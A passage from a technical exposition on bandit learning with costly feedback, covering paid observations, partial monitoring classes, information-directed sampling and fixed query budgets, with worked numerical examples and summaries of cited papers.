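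The agent can buy answers one at a time. If the first expert says "bad", one more answer can't change the agent's choice, so it pays for a second only after a "good", which happens 48% of the time. This plan costs 1.48c on average and gains 0.24 over ten rounds, so it is worthwhile when c is below about 0.16. Above that price, no plan for buying such answers is worthwhile. The agent that looks only one answer ahead won't buy at any positive price.

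The value of information is concave when each additional unit adds no more than the one before, but often it isn't. In the table, for example, the first answer adds nothing and the second adds 0.024. Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, explain why Radner and Stiglitz's result leads to the same pattern in general. If a small amount of information is worth nothing at the margin and a larger amount is worth something, the marginal value must rise somewhere in between. Radner and Stiglitz assumed a finite number of possible states and answers, and *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives conditions for the effect in a more general setting.

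The effect isn't universal. Whitmeyer proves that the value of information is concave throughout under one natural measure of its amount, but almost never under another, adversarial measure. The effect also depends on the kind of expert. If each expert knows the truth 3% of the time and otherwise admits to not knowing, the second adds slightly less than the first, because the first may already have given the answer. With such experts, an agent can safely estimate the value of one answer at a time.

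The clearest case is Pandora's Box, a problem described in *Contextual Pandora's Box* (Atsidakou, Caramanis and colleagues, 2022). A searcher can pay to open any of several closed boxes, sees exactly what is inside each one it opens, and finally keeps the best of them. The economist Martin Weitzman proved in 1979 that the searcher can give each box a score, called a reservation value, open the boxes in order of score, and stop when the best find beats the next score. When higher values are better, a box's score is the number r for which the contents exceed r by an average amount equal to the price of opening the box, counting shortfalls as zero. In the running example, the new action is a box that contains 10 or 0, and the old action is a sure 5. Setting 0.4 × (10 − r) equal to the price c gives r = 10 − 2.5c, which is above 5 exactly when c is below 2, the value of perfect information. Scoring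 each option separately works here because a single payment reveals a box's whole value, whereas one noisy reward gives only partial information about an action's value.

For noisy rewards that follow a normal distribution, a formula called the knowledge gradient gives the value of one observation. Let g be the gap between the agent's estimate for the observed action and the best of its other estimates. Let s be the standard deviation of the change that the observation will make to the estimate. The observation is then worth

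s × f(−g/s), where f(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z),

for each round in which the agent can use it. Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The value depends on the chance that the new estimate overtakes the leader, so it is tiny when s is small compared with g.

Suppose one action always earns 1 point. The agent estimates another action's average reward at 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and that action's individual rewards vary around its average with a standard deviation of 5. Observing one of those rewards is worth about six billionths of a point per round. Over 10,000 rounds that adds up to 0.00006 points, so an agent with a query cost of 1 would never make its first query.

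Valuing several observations as if they were one more precise observation corrects this. In this example, m observations give s² = m/(m + 25). Twenty-five observations are worth 0.025 a round, or about 250 over 10,000 rounds. Their query cost is 25, and the agent also loses about 25 in expected reward because it has to play an action that looks worse by 1 each time. The observations are therefore clearly worth making. The usual multi-step rule uses the batch size with the highest average value per observation, which here is about 26.

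When the value of information isn't concave, it can also be a mistake to spread observations evenly. According to *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, an agent with many identical-looking options and a limited number of measurements often does better to ignore some options and study the rest thoroughly. The paper also shows that the value becomes concave once the agent has measured each option enough times, so the risk of stopping too early is greatest at the beginning.

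### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Krueger and colleagues first presented their work at a workshop in 2016. At that time they knew of no efficient way to calculate the multi-step value for rewards that are successes or failures. They proposed a shortcut, the mind-changing cost heuristic, which estimates how many more observations it would take for the second-best action to catch up with the best. The agent pays if and only if

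c × m̂ < α × (expected regret of committing now),

where m̂ is the estimated number of observations and α is a constant that the designer sets. While the condition holds, a standard bandit algorithm picks the action. Once it fails, the agent plays the action that currently looks best for all remaining rounds and never pays again. (They propose separate methods for MDPs.)

To calculate the estimate m̂, the heuristic takes each action that trails the leader, adds one to the number of times the agent has observed it, and multiplies by how far it trails. It then squares this product, doubles the square and rounds up. The lowest result across actions is m̂. The heuristic squares the product because lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel, so a net surplus of d lucky results takes on the order of d² trials.

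Suppose the agent has seen the runner-up nine times and it trails by 0.2. Then m̂ is 2 × (10 × 0.2)² = 8. With c = 2, changing which action looks best would cost about 16. If α is 0.1, the agent keeps paying only while it expects to lose more than 160 by committing, which is 0.016 a round if 10,000 rounds remain. With c = 50, the threshold rises to 4,000, or 0.4 a round. An action that seems to be 0.2 ahead is very unlikely to lose that much per round on average, so the agent stops paying.

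Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic at prices of 2 and 50, over 10,000 rounds with success-or-failure rewards. They compared it with a multi-step knowledge gradient that used normal distributions as an approximation, and with two rules that ignore the price. One of those rules paid with probability 1/t in round t, and the other stopped paying once the underlying bandit algorithm had settled on one action. The heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more dependable across the two prices. In a further test with six actions and a price of 2, it did slightly better than stopping at a preset time, and it was less sensitive to the choice of α than that method was to the stopping time.

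The heuristic has held up fairly well since. Tucker and colleagues compared it with their own algorithms on pairs of actions with gaps of many sizes. The heuristic committed earlier and was much more likely to commit to the wrong action, which does little damage if the gap is small or the horizon short, and more as either grows. When they varied the query cost c, Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width did better at values of 1 or less, and the heuristic did better at higher values. The heuristic also did better than BAMCP++, a 2018 method that searches through possible futures and takes so much computation that its original experiments used bandits of at most 40 rounds.

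The main alternative to the heuristic in these tests was Delta Max Regret. This rule keeps an upper bound on future regret and requests another observation if it would lower that bound by more than c. Although the rule evaluates only the next observation, it doesn't stop too early. The bound tightens with each observation even when the leading action stays the same, so the rule never assigns the first observation zero value.

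The rule also works when the situation changes from round to round, and the agent can then choose in which situations to pay for an observation. Tucker and colleagues tried it on records from Yahoo's front page, where the agent recommended one of 20 articles to each visitor for 1,000 rounds, at prices of 0.01 and 0.1 per observation. After paying for its observations, the agent earned about as much as a regression model that had been fitted in advance to all the data at no charge. Fixed-N did poorly because it bought more observations than it needed.

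### Prices that differ between actions

Checking a short factual answer is cheap and checking a long legal argument is not, so a single price c is often unrealistic. Schur and colleagues let each action have its own price. If the actions tell the agent nothing about each other, their bound grows with

(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can do better than this by more than such factors. The corresponding bound for the algorithms of Tucker and colleagues contains the highest price and K^(2/3). With 50 actions, of which 49 cost 1 to observe and one costs 40, the factor in front of T^(2/3) falls from about 46 to about 4.5. Both figures leave out constants, so the real saving may be smaller.

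They also find that when one action is clearly the best, regret grows only with the logarithm of T for long enough horizons. Each inferior action adds a term proportional to (Δ + c)/Δ², where Δ is its gap to the best action and c is the cost of an observation. For an action that trails by 0.1 and costs 1 to observe, this ratio is 110, compared with 10 if observations were free.

An agent can also save money by learning about an expensive action from cheap ones that resemble it, as Schur and colleagues' main algorithm does. In simulations in which the expensive actions had cheap neighbors, its regret hardly changed as the highest price rose, while the regret of Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width increased. It also did better than both on a problem built from power plant records, with 16 actions and prices between 1 and 5. These comparisons somewhat favor the new algorithm, because the older ones assume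 a single price and Schur and colleagues gave them the highest price in each problem. However, the new algorithm also did better in simulations where every observation cost the same.

### Paying to see actions the agent did not take

Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, study a related model in which the agent can pay to observe the rewards of any number of actions in each round, including actions it did not take, at a price of c each. They also drop the assumption that average rewards stay the same, so the rewards may follow any sequence, including one an adversary has chosen to mislead the agent.

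Querying first and then stopping fails in this setting, since the best action may change as soon as the agent stops looking. It has to keep paying now and then for as long as it runs. The overall cost nevertheless grows at the same rate as before. If the agent pays at random in a fraction p of the rounds, it makes m = pT queries, and the rough formula cm + T/√m still describes the trade. With 10,000 rounds and a price of 1, the best fraction is about 3%, so the agent makes the same 292 queries but spreads them out, roughly one every 34 rounds. Seldin and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret is at most proportional to

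(cK ln K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √(T ln K),

and that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case. If observations are free, only the second term remains.

An agent that prepares for an adversary will pay too much if there isn't one. Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, give a single algorithm that does well in both cases without knowing which one it faces. Against an adversary, its regret has the same order as that of Seldin and colleagues. If average rewards are in fact stable, its regret is at most proportional to

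max(c, 1) × K log K × log T / Δ²,

where Δ is the gap between the best action and the second best. Going from 10,000 rounds to 80,000 multiplies T^(2/3) by 4 but log T by only 1.2.

The algorithm gets this result by balancing three sources of regret: noisy estimates when observations are rare, the need to avoid settling on one action too soon, and the cost of the extra observations. In each round, it sets its learning rate and observation rate so that the three stay roughly equal. As it comes to favor one action, all three shrink and it pays for observations less often.

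*Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) extends this to agents that see information about the situation before each choice, such as a description of the user who will get a recommendation. Such an agent could ask users for ratings, but asking too often would annoy them. If d numbers describe each situation, the worst-case bound becomes (cKd)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

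Baudry and colleagues offer two algorithms that reach this bound but have different guarantees when rewards are stable. In that case, the first algorithm's regret grows only with log T, although its guarantee gets much weaker if some situations are rare. The second avoids that weakness, but its guarantee includes extra logarithmic factors. The second looks safer for a recommendation service with many unusual users. Both guarantees assume that the agent knows exactly how often each situation occurs, which a real service would have to estimate.

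## Choosing when actions do not reveal their own reward

A shop that offers a product for $2 sees whether the customer buys it, but not whether the same customer would have paid $3. A spam filter that moves a message to the spam folder may never receive feedback on whether the message belonged there. An agent in this position can repeat an action thousands of times without learning how good it is. It may have to learn this from another action that it would never choose for the reward.

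Partial monitoring is the general theory of such problems. It specifies separately what each action earns and what it reveals, both of which depend on the state of the world. The agent knows from the start how they depend on the state, but it doesn't know the state itself. Ordinary bandits and problems where observing a reward has a cost are special cases.

### Writing down what each action reveals

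Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, describe the world by an unknown list of numbers θ. Each action a has a list of reward features φ_a, and its average reward is

φ_a · θ,

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Each action also has an observation map M_a, a table of numbers that determines what the agent sees afterwards:

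M_a θ + noise.

The agent sees its reward only if the observation map reveals it. In an ordinary bandit, the map and the reward features are the same, so the agent always sees a noisy version of its reward.

Paid rewards fit this form. Suppose there are two actions with unknown averages μ₁ and μ₂, and let θ = (μ₁, μ₂, 1). Each action then comes in two versions:

| Choice | Reward features | Average reward | What the agent sees |
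|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1, unpaid | (1, 0, 0) | μ₁ | nothing |
| Action 1, paid | (1, 0, −c) | μ₁ − c | μ₁ + noise |
| Action 2, unpaid | (0, 1, 0) | μ₂ | nothing |
| Action 2, paid | (0, 1, −c) | μ₂ − c | μ₂ + noise |

### Global and local observability

To choose well, the agent needs only the differences between rewards. A problem is globally observable if the agent can work out every difference that matters by combining observations from all its actions. In symbols, for any two actions a and b that could each be the best one, there must be weights w_z such that

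φ_a − φ_b = Σ M_zᵀ w_z,

where the sum runs over all actions z. The weights tell the agent how to add up its average observations to estimate the difference. In the table, the difference between the two unpaid actions is (1, −1, 0), which is the first paid observation minus the second, so the problem is globally observable. (The equation has to hold only for the parts of θ that can vary. The last entry here is always 1, so there is nothing to learn about it.)

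Local observability asks for more. The agent must be able to estimate the differences without using actions that it already knows to be bad. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020), in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring*, state the condition as follows. Take any convex set C of values for θ, and let P(C) be the actions that are best for at least one value in C. Then

φ_a − φ_b ∈ span{M_zᵀ : z ∈ P(C)} for all a and b in P(C),

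where the span contains everything that weighted sums of the observation maps can produce.

We can think of C as the set of values the agent still considers plausible. As evidence accumulates, C shrinks, and the rewards of the actions in P(C) become nearly equal. If those actions supply the evidence, the agent loses little reward with each further observation. If it has to take actions outside P(C) to get evidence, it may lose a fixed amount of reward each time, however close the remaining candidates are.

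Dueling bandits show how the available observations can affect the difficulty of a problem. The agent picks two options at once and receives the reward of both, but sees only a noisy difference between them. Comparing A with B never earns less than picking the worse of the two twice, and it reveals the difference the agent needs to choose between them, so the problem is locally observable. Kirschner and colleagues also consider a version in which the agent can compare only certain pairs. If it can compare A with B and B with C, but not A with C, it has to keep using B to choose between A and C, even if B is much worse than both. The problem is then only globally observable. If no chain of comparisons connects A to C, the problem is not globally observable either.

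### Four classes of problem

These conditions determine how fast regret has to grow. The table gives the lowest worst-case regret any algorithm can achieve, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Class | Condition | Worst-case regret over T rounds | With T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever θ is | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable, but not trivial | √T | 100 |
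| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | 464 |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | T | 10,000 |

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) proved that no other rates are possible when there are only two outcomes, apart from some degenerate cases. Kirschner and colleagues proved the same for every linear problem with finitely many actions, up to logarithmic factors. With infinitely many actions, the rate can also depend on the shape of the action set, and nobody has a full classification.

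*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains the classes by how much reward the agent must give up to get information. In an easy problem it can learn from actions that lose little reward, while in a hard one it has to take an action that loses a lot. In a hopeless problem it can't get the information at all.

*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) points out that an action can therefore decide the problem's class even if it is never the best choice. For example, if the agent with paid rewards could no longer pay, it would see nothing and its problem would go from hard to hopeless.

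What the agent knows about θ in advance also matters. In one example from Kirschner and colleagues, the first action earns 1 in both possible outcomes, the second earns 0 in both, and neither reveals anything. If θ is a probability distribution over the two outcomes, the problem is trivial because the first action is always better. If θ can be any pair of numbers of bounded size, including negative ones, the second action might be better, and the agent has no way to check.

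### When the query can be the best action

Whether a query leads to an easy or a hard problem depends on whether the query could itself be the right thing to do. The spam filter shows this most clearly. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, give it three actions, with the following losses (a loss is a negative reward):

| Action | Message is spam | Message is legitimate | Reveals the truth |
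|---|---|---|---|
| Spam folder | 0 | 1 | no |
| Inbox | 1 | 0 | no |
| Ask the user | c | c | yes |

If a fraction p of messages are spam, sending a message to the inbox loses p on average, sending it to the spam folder loses 1 − p, and asking loses c. With c = 0.2, asking is best whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose p is close to 0.2 and the agent can't tell whether to ask or to use the inbox. The problem is easy because asking gives the agent the information it needs to decide, and adds almost no loss when the two actions are nearly tied.

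With c = 0.7, asking is never best. The difficult case is now p near 0.5, where the agent has to choose between the inbox and the spam folder. Neither choice reveals anything, and each question gives 0.2 less reward than a guess, however close p is to 0.5.

Lattimore and Szepesvári put the dividing line at c = 1/2. Below it the problem is locally observable, and above it only globally observable. At exactly 1/2 it is still locally observable, although asking can then only tie for best. If asking is free, the problem is trivial. Some descriptions of this problem, under its usual name of label-efficient prediction, simply call it hard. *Randomized Confidence Bounds for Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2024) does so, but it sets the price of a question at 1, as much as the loss from a wrong label. (The same name also covers a version with a fixed limit on the number of questions.)

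Apple tasting is an easy problem with a similar setup. A grower either sells each apple untasted or tastes it, after which it can't be sold. Only tasting reveals whether an apple is rotten, but tasting is also the right choice if enough of the apples are rotten.

*Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin et al., 2026) applies apple tasting to a service that runs two language models. A weak model answers every prompt at almost no cost. The service can send out this answer or pay 1 to use a strong model's answer, which is assumed to be always right. Sending out a wrong answer incurs a loss greater than 1, say 2.5. Sending out the weak answer reveals nothing, while consulting the strong model shows whether the two agree. With a loss of 2.5, if the weak model is wrong on more than 40% of prompts, the strong model is the better choice even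 without the information it provides. Consulting the strong model is enough to compute the loss from sending out the weak answer minus the loss from using the strong one, which is −1 when the models agree and 1.5 when they don't. Since consulting the strong model is one of the two actions being compared, the problem is locally observable.

The running example has this structure as well, since the new action reveals its own reward and may turn out to be best.

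A low price makes the spam filter problem easy, but with paid rewards it only reduces the regret, because the query is never the best action at any price above zero.

The class also affects how long the agent should keep asking. With paid rewards, it should eventually stop. A spam filter with c = 0.2 should never stop if half its messages are spam, because the query cost is lower than the expected loss from guessing.

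### Information-directed sampling

An agent that knows where to get information must still decide when to get it. As with paid rewards, optimism and Thompson sampling don't help if the only source of information is an action that can't be best. Lattimore and Szepesvári give an example in which either all messages are spam or none are, with equal probability. Thompson sampling draws one of the two cases at random and picks the folder that would be right in that case. It learns nothing from this, so it guesses again in the next round. Over 10,000 rounds it loses 5,000 on average, while a single question would have revealed the true case for a loss of c.

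Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose a rule that compares the price of each action with what it reveals. In each round, the agent takes four steps:

1. Estimate the gap Δ(a) of each action, which is the regret the agent expects from taking it in this round.
2. Calculate the information gain I(a), which is how much the action's result should reduce the agent's uncertainty about which action is best, measured as entropy.
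3. Find the probabilities for choosing among the actions that make the following ratio as small as possible:

   (average gap)² / (average information gain).

4. Draw an action with these probabilities, observe the result and update.

The ratio is the squared regret per bit of information. A low value means the agent loses little or learns a lot. Russo and Van Roy prove that the agent never needs to randomize among more than two actions to minimize the ratio.

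One of their examples has K ordinary actions, numbered 1 to K, and one special action. One ordinary action, equally likely to be any of the K, earns 1 and the others earn 0. The special action earns 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the ordinary action that earns 1. It never earns more than 1/2, so it can't be the best action, but taking it once reveals which action is best.

With K = 100, UCB and Thompson sampling try the ordinary actions one by one and lose about 50 on average before they find the good one. Taking the special action loses just under 1. An ordinary action has a gap of 0.99 and yields 0.08 bits, for a ratio of about 12, while the special action has a gap of 0.97 and yields 6.6 bits, for a ratio of 0.14. Information-directed sampling therefore takes the special action in the first round and the good action from then on.

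An agent can also gain information by testing several possibilities together. In another of their examples, one of d items is valuable, and the agent can choose any group of items. If the group contains the valuable item, the agent receives its value divided by the number of items in the group. Thompson sampling and UCB test items one at a time, because the best choice is always a single item. Information-directed sampling tests half of the remaining items each round. With 1,024 items, it needs 10 rounds, whereas testing one item at a time can take about a thousand.

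### How often to query

The rule is easiest to understand with two actions. Suppose the favored action has an expected regret of d and reveals nothing, and the query has an expected regret of c and reveals I bits. If the agent queries with probability p, the ratio is

(d + p(c − d))² / (pI).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p(c − d) = d, so

p = d / (c − d).

The agent queries with probability p, chosen so that p(c − d) = d. The left side is the extra regret it accepts by querying, and the right side is what it expects to lose by not knowing. Its expected regret in such a round is the sum of the two, 2d. If c is below 2d, p would exceed 1, so the agent always queries.

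With c = 0.5, the probabilities are:

| Expected regret of the favored action (d) | Probability of querying |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 100% |
| 0.2 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 2% |

The row for 0.05 could describe a spam filter that assigns a 5% probability to a certain sender's messages all being spam, and 95% to none being spam. Putting a message in the inbox has an expected regret of 0.05, and asking has a regret of 0.5 whether or not the messages are spam. The filter asks with probability 11% in each round until it has asked once.

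Information-directed sampling is a reasonable compromise for an agent that doesn't know how long it will run. In this example, its regret is at most twice the minimum for any number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the best plan is to ask at once, which has a regret of 0.5. Information-directed sampling waits eight rounds on average before asking and has a regret of about 0.9. Over five rounds, the best plan is never to ask, which has a regret of 0.25, compared with about 0.4 for information-directed sampling.

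The amount of information I does not appear in the formula for p because it only scales the whole ratio by a constant, which doesn't change where the minimum is. If the agent has only one expert to ask, it therefore asks equally often at first whether that expert is reliable or not. A reliable expert's answers then make d fall quickly, so the agent soon stops asking.

The amount of information matters again when there are several sources. If every query has a gap above 2d, the agent picks the one with the lowest extra cost per bit, (c − d)/I. Suppose d = 0.05, a specialist costs 0.5 and gives 0.2 bits, and a novice costs 0.2 and gives 0.05 bits. The extra cost per bit is 2.25 for the specialist and 3 for the novice, so the agent consults the specialist, again with probability 11%. If the novice gave 0.1 bits instead, the novice's extra cost would be 1.5 per bit, and the agent would consult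 the novice with probability 33%.

The formula also changes slightly for paid rewards, where the agent pays on top of taking its favored action. The query's expected regret is then d + c, and the probability of paying becomes d/c, or 1 if c is below d.

### Why the rule mixes actions at random

Russo and Van Roy justify choosing actions at random with an example close to the running one. The first action succeeds half the time. The second succeeds 3/4 of the time with probability p₀ and otherwise 1/4 of the time. Consider a rule without randomness that depends only on the agent's current beliefs. Once the rule picks the first action, the agent learns nothing, so its beliefs stay the same and the rule picks the first action forever. The only way to avoid this is to pick the second action whatever the agent believes, which is just as bad if the second action is the worse one.

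With p₀ = 0.2, the first action has an expected regret of 0.05 and the second has an expected regret of 0.2, so information-directed sampling tries the second with probability 1/3. If the second action succeeds once, p₀ rises to 3/7 and information-directed sampling is certain to try it again. If it fails once, p₀ falls to 1/13 and the probability of trying it again falls to 1/11.

In this example too, an agent that values one observation at a time stops too early. When p₀ is 1/4 or less, an agent that uses the knowledge gradient never tries the second action, and with p₀ = 0.2 its expected regret is 500 over 10,000 rounds. Information-directed sampling avoids the problem because it counts any reduction in uncertainty about the best action, even if that reduction doesn't yet change which action the agent chooses.

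### Why one rule works in every class

Kirschner and colleagues prove that information-directed sampling achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, in all problems with a finite number of actions. The algorithm does not need the problem's class as an input.

Their version doesn't need a prior. The agent fits θ to its observations by least squares and keeps a set of values that are still plausible. The gap of an action is the most that it could fall short of the best action for any plausible θ. The information gain is

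I(a) = ½ log det(1 + M_a V⁻¹ M_aᵀ),

where V summarizes the observations so far, 1 is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. It measures how much the observation would shrink the plausible set. If the action measures a single number and V starts at 1, the first measurement has a gain of 0.35 and the hundredth a gain of 0.005.

The proof begins by rearranging the definition of the ratio. If Ψ is the ratio in a given round, the gap in that round is √(ΨI). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the gaps over all rounds is at most

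√(sum of the ratios × total information gained).

In Russo and Van Roy's version, the total information the agent gains can't exceed its initial uncertainty about which action is best, which is 0.97 bits in the running example. In the version without a prior, the total grows only with the logarithm of T. With these limits on total information, the regret bound depends mainly on the ratios.

In an easy problem, the actions that are still plausible give enough information to keep the ratio below a constant. The sum of T ratios is then proportional to T, and the regret is proportional to √T.

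In a hard problem, the ratio can rise as the agent gets closer to the answer. Let δ be the gap of the action that looks best. Global observability guarantees that some action has an information gain of at least a constant times δ², because a mistake of size δ must be detectable through some action. However, that action may have a large gap. Mixing it with the action that looks best keeps the ratio below a constant divided by δ, but this bound grows without limit as δ approaches zero.

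The 2020 paper solves this by splitting the rounds at a threshold η. Rounds with a gap below η add at most ηT to the regret. In the remaining rounds the ratio is at most about 1/η, so they add about √(T/η). Setting η = T^(−1/3) makes both terms equal to T^(2/3), which matches the coin-flipping argument for paid rewards. The threshold appears only in the proof, so the agent never has to calculate it.

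The two remaining classes, trivial and hopeless problems, do not need this argument. In a trivial problem, the best action has a gap of zero, so the ratio is zero and the agent always takes that action. In a hopeless problem, no algorithm can avoid regret proportional to T.

Russo and Van Roy also ran simulations on ordinary bandits, and information-directed sampling did better than UCB and Thompson sampling, which are already very good on these problems. So using it on problems that don't require it doesn't seem to hurt performance much.

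### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee concerns only how regret grows with T. Lattimore and Szepesvári warn that the constant in front depends on the problem and is poorly understood. For hard problems described by a finite table, the bound of Kirschner and colleagues contains the cube root of

m × d × k^(d+2),

where k is the number of actions, d the number of outcomes and m the number of different signals. With ten actions, ten outcomes and two signals, the product is 2 × 10¹³. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than T, so the bound is informative only for more than about 20 trillion rounds, even before counting its other factors. For easy problems without degenerate or duplicate actions, the corresponding product is 4k²m³, which is 3,200 here. These are upper bounds, and the real regret may be far lower.

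A worst-case rate can also overstate how hard a problem usually is. Tsuchiya and Ito prove logarithmic regret for paid observations under stable conditions, and the same rate is possible in other hard problems if one action is clearly best.

The choice of information measure matters in practice, because the determinant formula counts any reduction in uncertainty about θ, including parts of θ that are irrelevant to the decision. Russo and Van Roy give the example of a shop that can show a customer any selection of products. Showing all of them is always best, because the customer will pick a favorite. An agent that values information about the customer's whole ranking will remove the favorite to find out what comes second, then remove that one too, whereas an agent that measures information about the best action shows everything from the start. Kirschner and colleagues offer a directed measure,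 with the same guarantees, that counts only information relevant to the difference between the most optimistic and most pessimistic plausible values of θ.

Calculating the ratio can be slow. The basic algorithm compares every pair of actions in every round, so it takes ten thousand times as long with a hundred times as many actions. Kirschner and colleagues compare each action only with the one that looks best, so their method takes only a hundred times as long. The resulting mixture has a ratio at most a third above the minimum. Even this is too slow if the actions are all possible combinations of many items. In the version with a prior, the information gain can also be hard to calculate.

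The rule also ignores the horizon. In the running example, the old action has an expected regret of 0.2 in the current round and the new one 0.3. Since 0.3 is less than twice 0.2, the agent tries the new action at once. If it could also ask before acting, asking would have an expected regret of c and reveal the same information as a trial, so the agent would ask whenever c is below 0.3. This threshold is correct when two or more rounds remain. But the agent would do the same in the last round, when hedging is better than a trial and a question is worth at most 0.2. For a short task with a known end, calculating the value of information directly is better.

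The rule in this form also does not account for lasting harm. If a failed trial of the new action traps the agent, the gap for the current round is still 0.3, so the agent tries it at once, just as UCB does. Avoiding this requires an MDP version of the rule, in which the gap includes everything the agent could lose later. Researchers have developed several since 2017, including one in a 2022 analysis by Hao and Lattimore that proves regret bounds. These versions have the same computational problem on a larger scale, because the agent has to estimate gaps and information gains for whole policies.

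### Different situations in different rounds

A real spam filter sees a context, such as the text of the message, and p varies with it. Contexts can make learning easier. Kirschner and colleagues give the example of a business in which some customers agree to answer questions and others don't. If the agent minimizes the ratio separately for each customer, it has no useful choice when a customer refuses to answer, since the information gain is zero. If it minimizes one ratio over all the customers it expects to see, it can learn from those who answer and use what it learns with the rest. Their proof assumes that the agent knows how often each kind of customer appears.

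An alternative replaces the ratio with a difference. Estimation-to-decisions, a method from 2021, balances regret against information at a fixed exchange rate λ. In a simplified form described by Kirschner and colleagues, the agent takes the action with the lowest value of

gap − λ × information gain.

With one favored action and one query, the agent queries when the extra regret c − d is below λI. The amount of information now affects the decision even if there is only one source, and the agent doesn't need to randomize. However, someone has to choose λ, and the best value depends on quantities that are usually unknown.

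The full method requires the agent to solve a difficult optimization problem in every round. Balagopalan and colleagues replace it with two simple rules that still achieve the best rates in T, and that work with any prediction model that is accurate enough. For hard problems, the agent takes the action that looks best and, in a small fraction of rounds, picks one at random. The fraction falls as T^(−1/3), which is about 5% for 10,000 rounds if constants are left out. For easy problems, the agent picks each action other than the favorite with probability

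1 / (k + κ × gap),

where k is the number of actions, the gap is how much worse the action looks than the favorite, and κ controls how much the agent explores.

Take the service with two language models, where a wrong answer costs 2.5, and suppose κ is 40:

| Chance that the weak model is wrong | Expected cost of the weak answer | Cost of the strong answer | Probability of using the strong model |
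|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.10 | 1 | 3% |
| 32% | 0.80 | 1 | 10% |
| 38% | 0.95 | 1 | 25% |

The agent explores most where the choice is close and exploring costs little.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested this rule on 12,648 yes-or-no questions, with the small Qwen2.5-0.5B as the weak model and Llama 2 13B as the strong one. The agent saw statistics about the weak model's uncertainty and summaries of that model's internal state and of the prompt. They tried nine penalties for a wrong answer, between 1.8 and 3.3. On average, the rule had a lower total loss than CBPSide, an older method based on confidence intervals. A version with a more flexible prediction model also beat a method based on Thompson sampling. Simply exploring first and then committing was competitive too, even though its worst-case rate is only T^(2/3). Balagopalan and colleagues attribute this to having few questions relative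 to the 138 numbers describing each one.

In simulations of label-efficient prediction, where each question incurred a loss of between 0.1 and just under 0.5, the rule consistently beat CBPSide and exploring first. It did about as well as RandCBPSide, the method from *Randomized Confidence Bounds for Stochastic Partial Monitoring*, and takes less computation.

These results somewhat overstate how well all the methods would perform, because the researchers tuned each one with knowledge of the final costs. They also simplify the service by assuming that the strong model is always right and that every mistake is equally bad, whereas a wrong answer to a medical question may do far more damage than one to a trivia question. Balagopalan and colleagues leave losses that depend on the prompt to future work.

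## Spending a fixed number of queries

When each query has a price, the agent can make as many as it is willing to pay for. A query budget B instead limits the number of queries. Suppose a medical expert has time for exactly 100 questions. Asking them doesn't reduce the agent's reward, and the agent can't give up reward to ask more. But a query used in one place can't be used elsewhere, so each query has a shadow price, which is the reward that its best alternative use would have brought.

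For a single long bandit, the rough formula for paid observations still applies without the payments, so an agent that makes B observations has a regret of about T/√B. One more query lowers this by about

T/(2B^(3/2)),

which is how steeply T/√B falls as B grows. With T = 10,000, and leaving out constants as before:

| Budget (B) | Regret | Saved by one more query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 |
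| 292 | 585 | 1 |
| 400 | 500 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.005 |

An agent that pays 1 per observation also chooses to make 292 observations, so a budget of 292 and a price of 1 lead to the same behavior. The behavior differs when the task changes. If the horizon is eight times as long, the paying agent buys four times as many observations. The agent with the budget still has 292, and its shadow price rises from 1 to 8.

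### Where a scarce query should go

In the ten-round example, a query gains 0.3 over the best alternative if the agent can safely try the new action, and 2 if the new action may be a trap. Suppose an agent faces one decision of each kind and has one query. If it asks about the possible trap and explores in the safe case, it earns 7 + 6.7 = 13.7. If it uses the query in the safe case instead, it earns 7 + 5 = 12.

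The same calculation works for a longer list. Here are five separate decisions, each with a 0.4 chance that the new action is good:

| Decision | Best choice without a query | Reward without | Reward with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, 10 rounds | explore | 6.7 | 7 | 0.3 |
| Reversible, 100 rounds | explore | 69.7 | 70 | 0.3 |
| Trap, 4 rounds | hedge | 2 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Trap, 10 rounds | hedge | 5 | 7 | 2 |
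| Trap, 20 rounds | hedge | 10 | 14 | 4 |

With two queries, the agent should ask about the 20-round and 10-round traps, for a gain of 6. Asking about the first two decisions in the table would gain 0.6. A query adds little on the 100-round decision, even though it has by far the most reward at stake, because a single trial there does nearly as well as an answer.

With a budget of two queries, the shadow price is 0.8, the gain from a third query. A fourth would gain only 0.3. The agent could also reach the right allocation by treating each query as if it had a price between 0.8 and 2. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) proves a general version for systems that can consult an expert on at most a share β of their cases. The best rule is to ask only when the expected gain is above the (1 − β) quantile of all the gains. With β = 40%, the system asks about the two cases in five with the largest expected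 gains.

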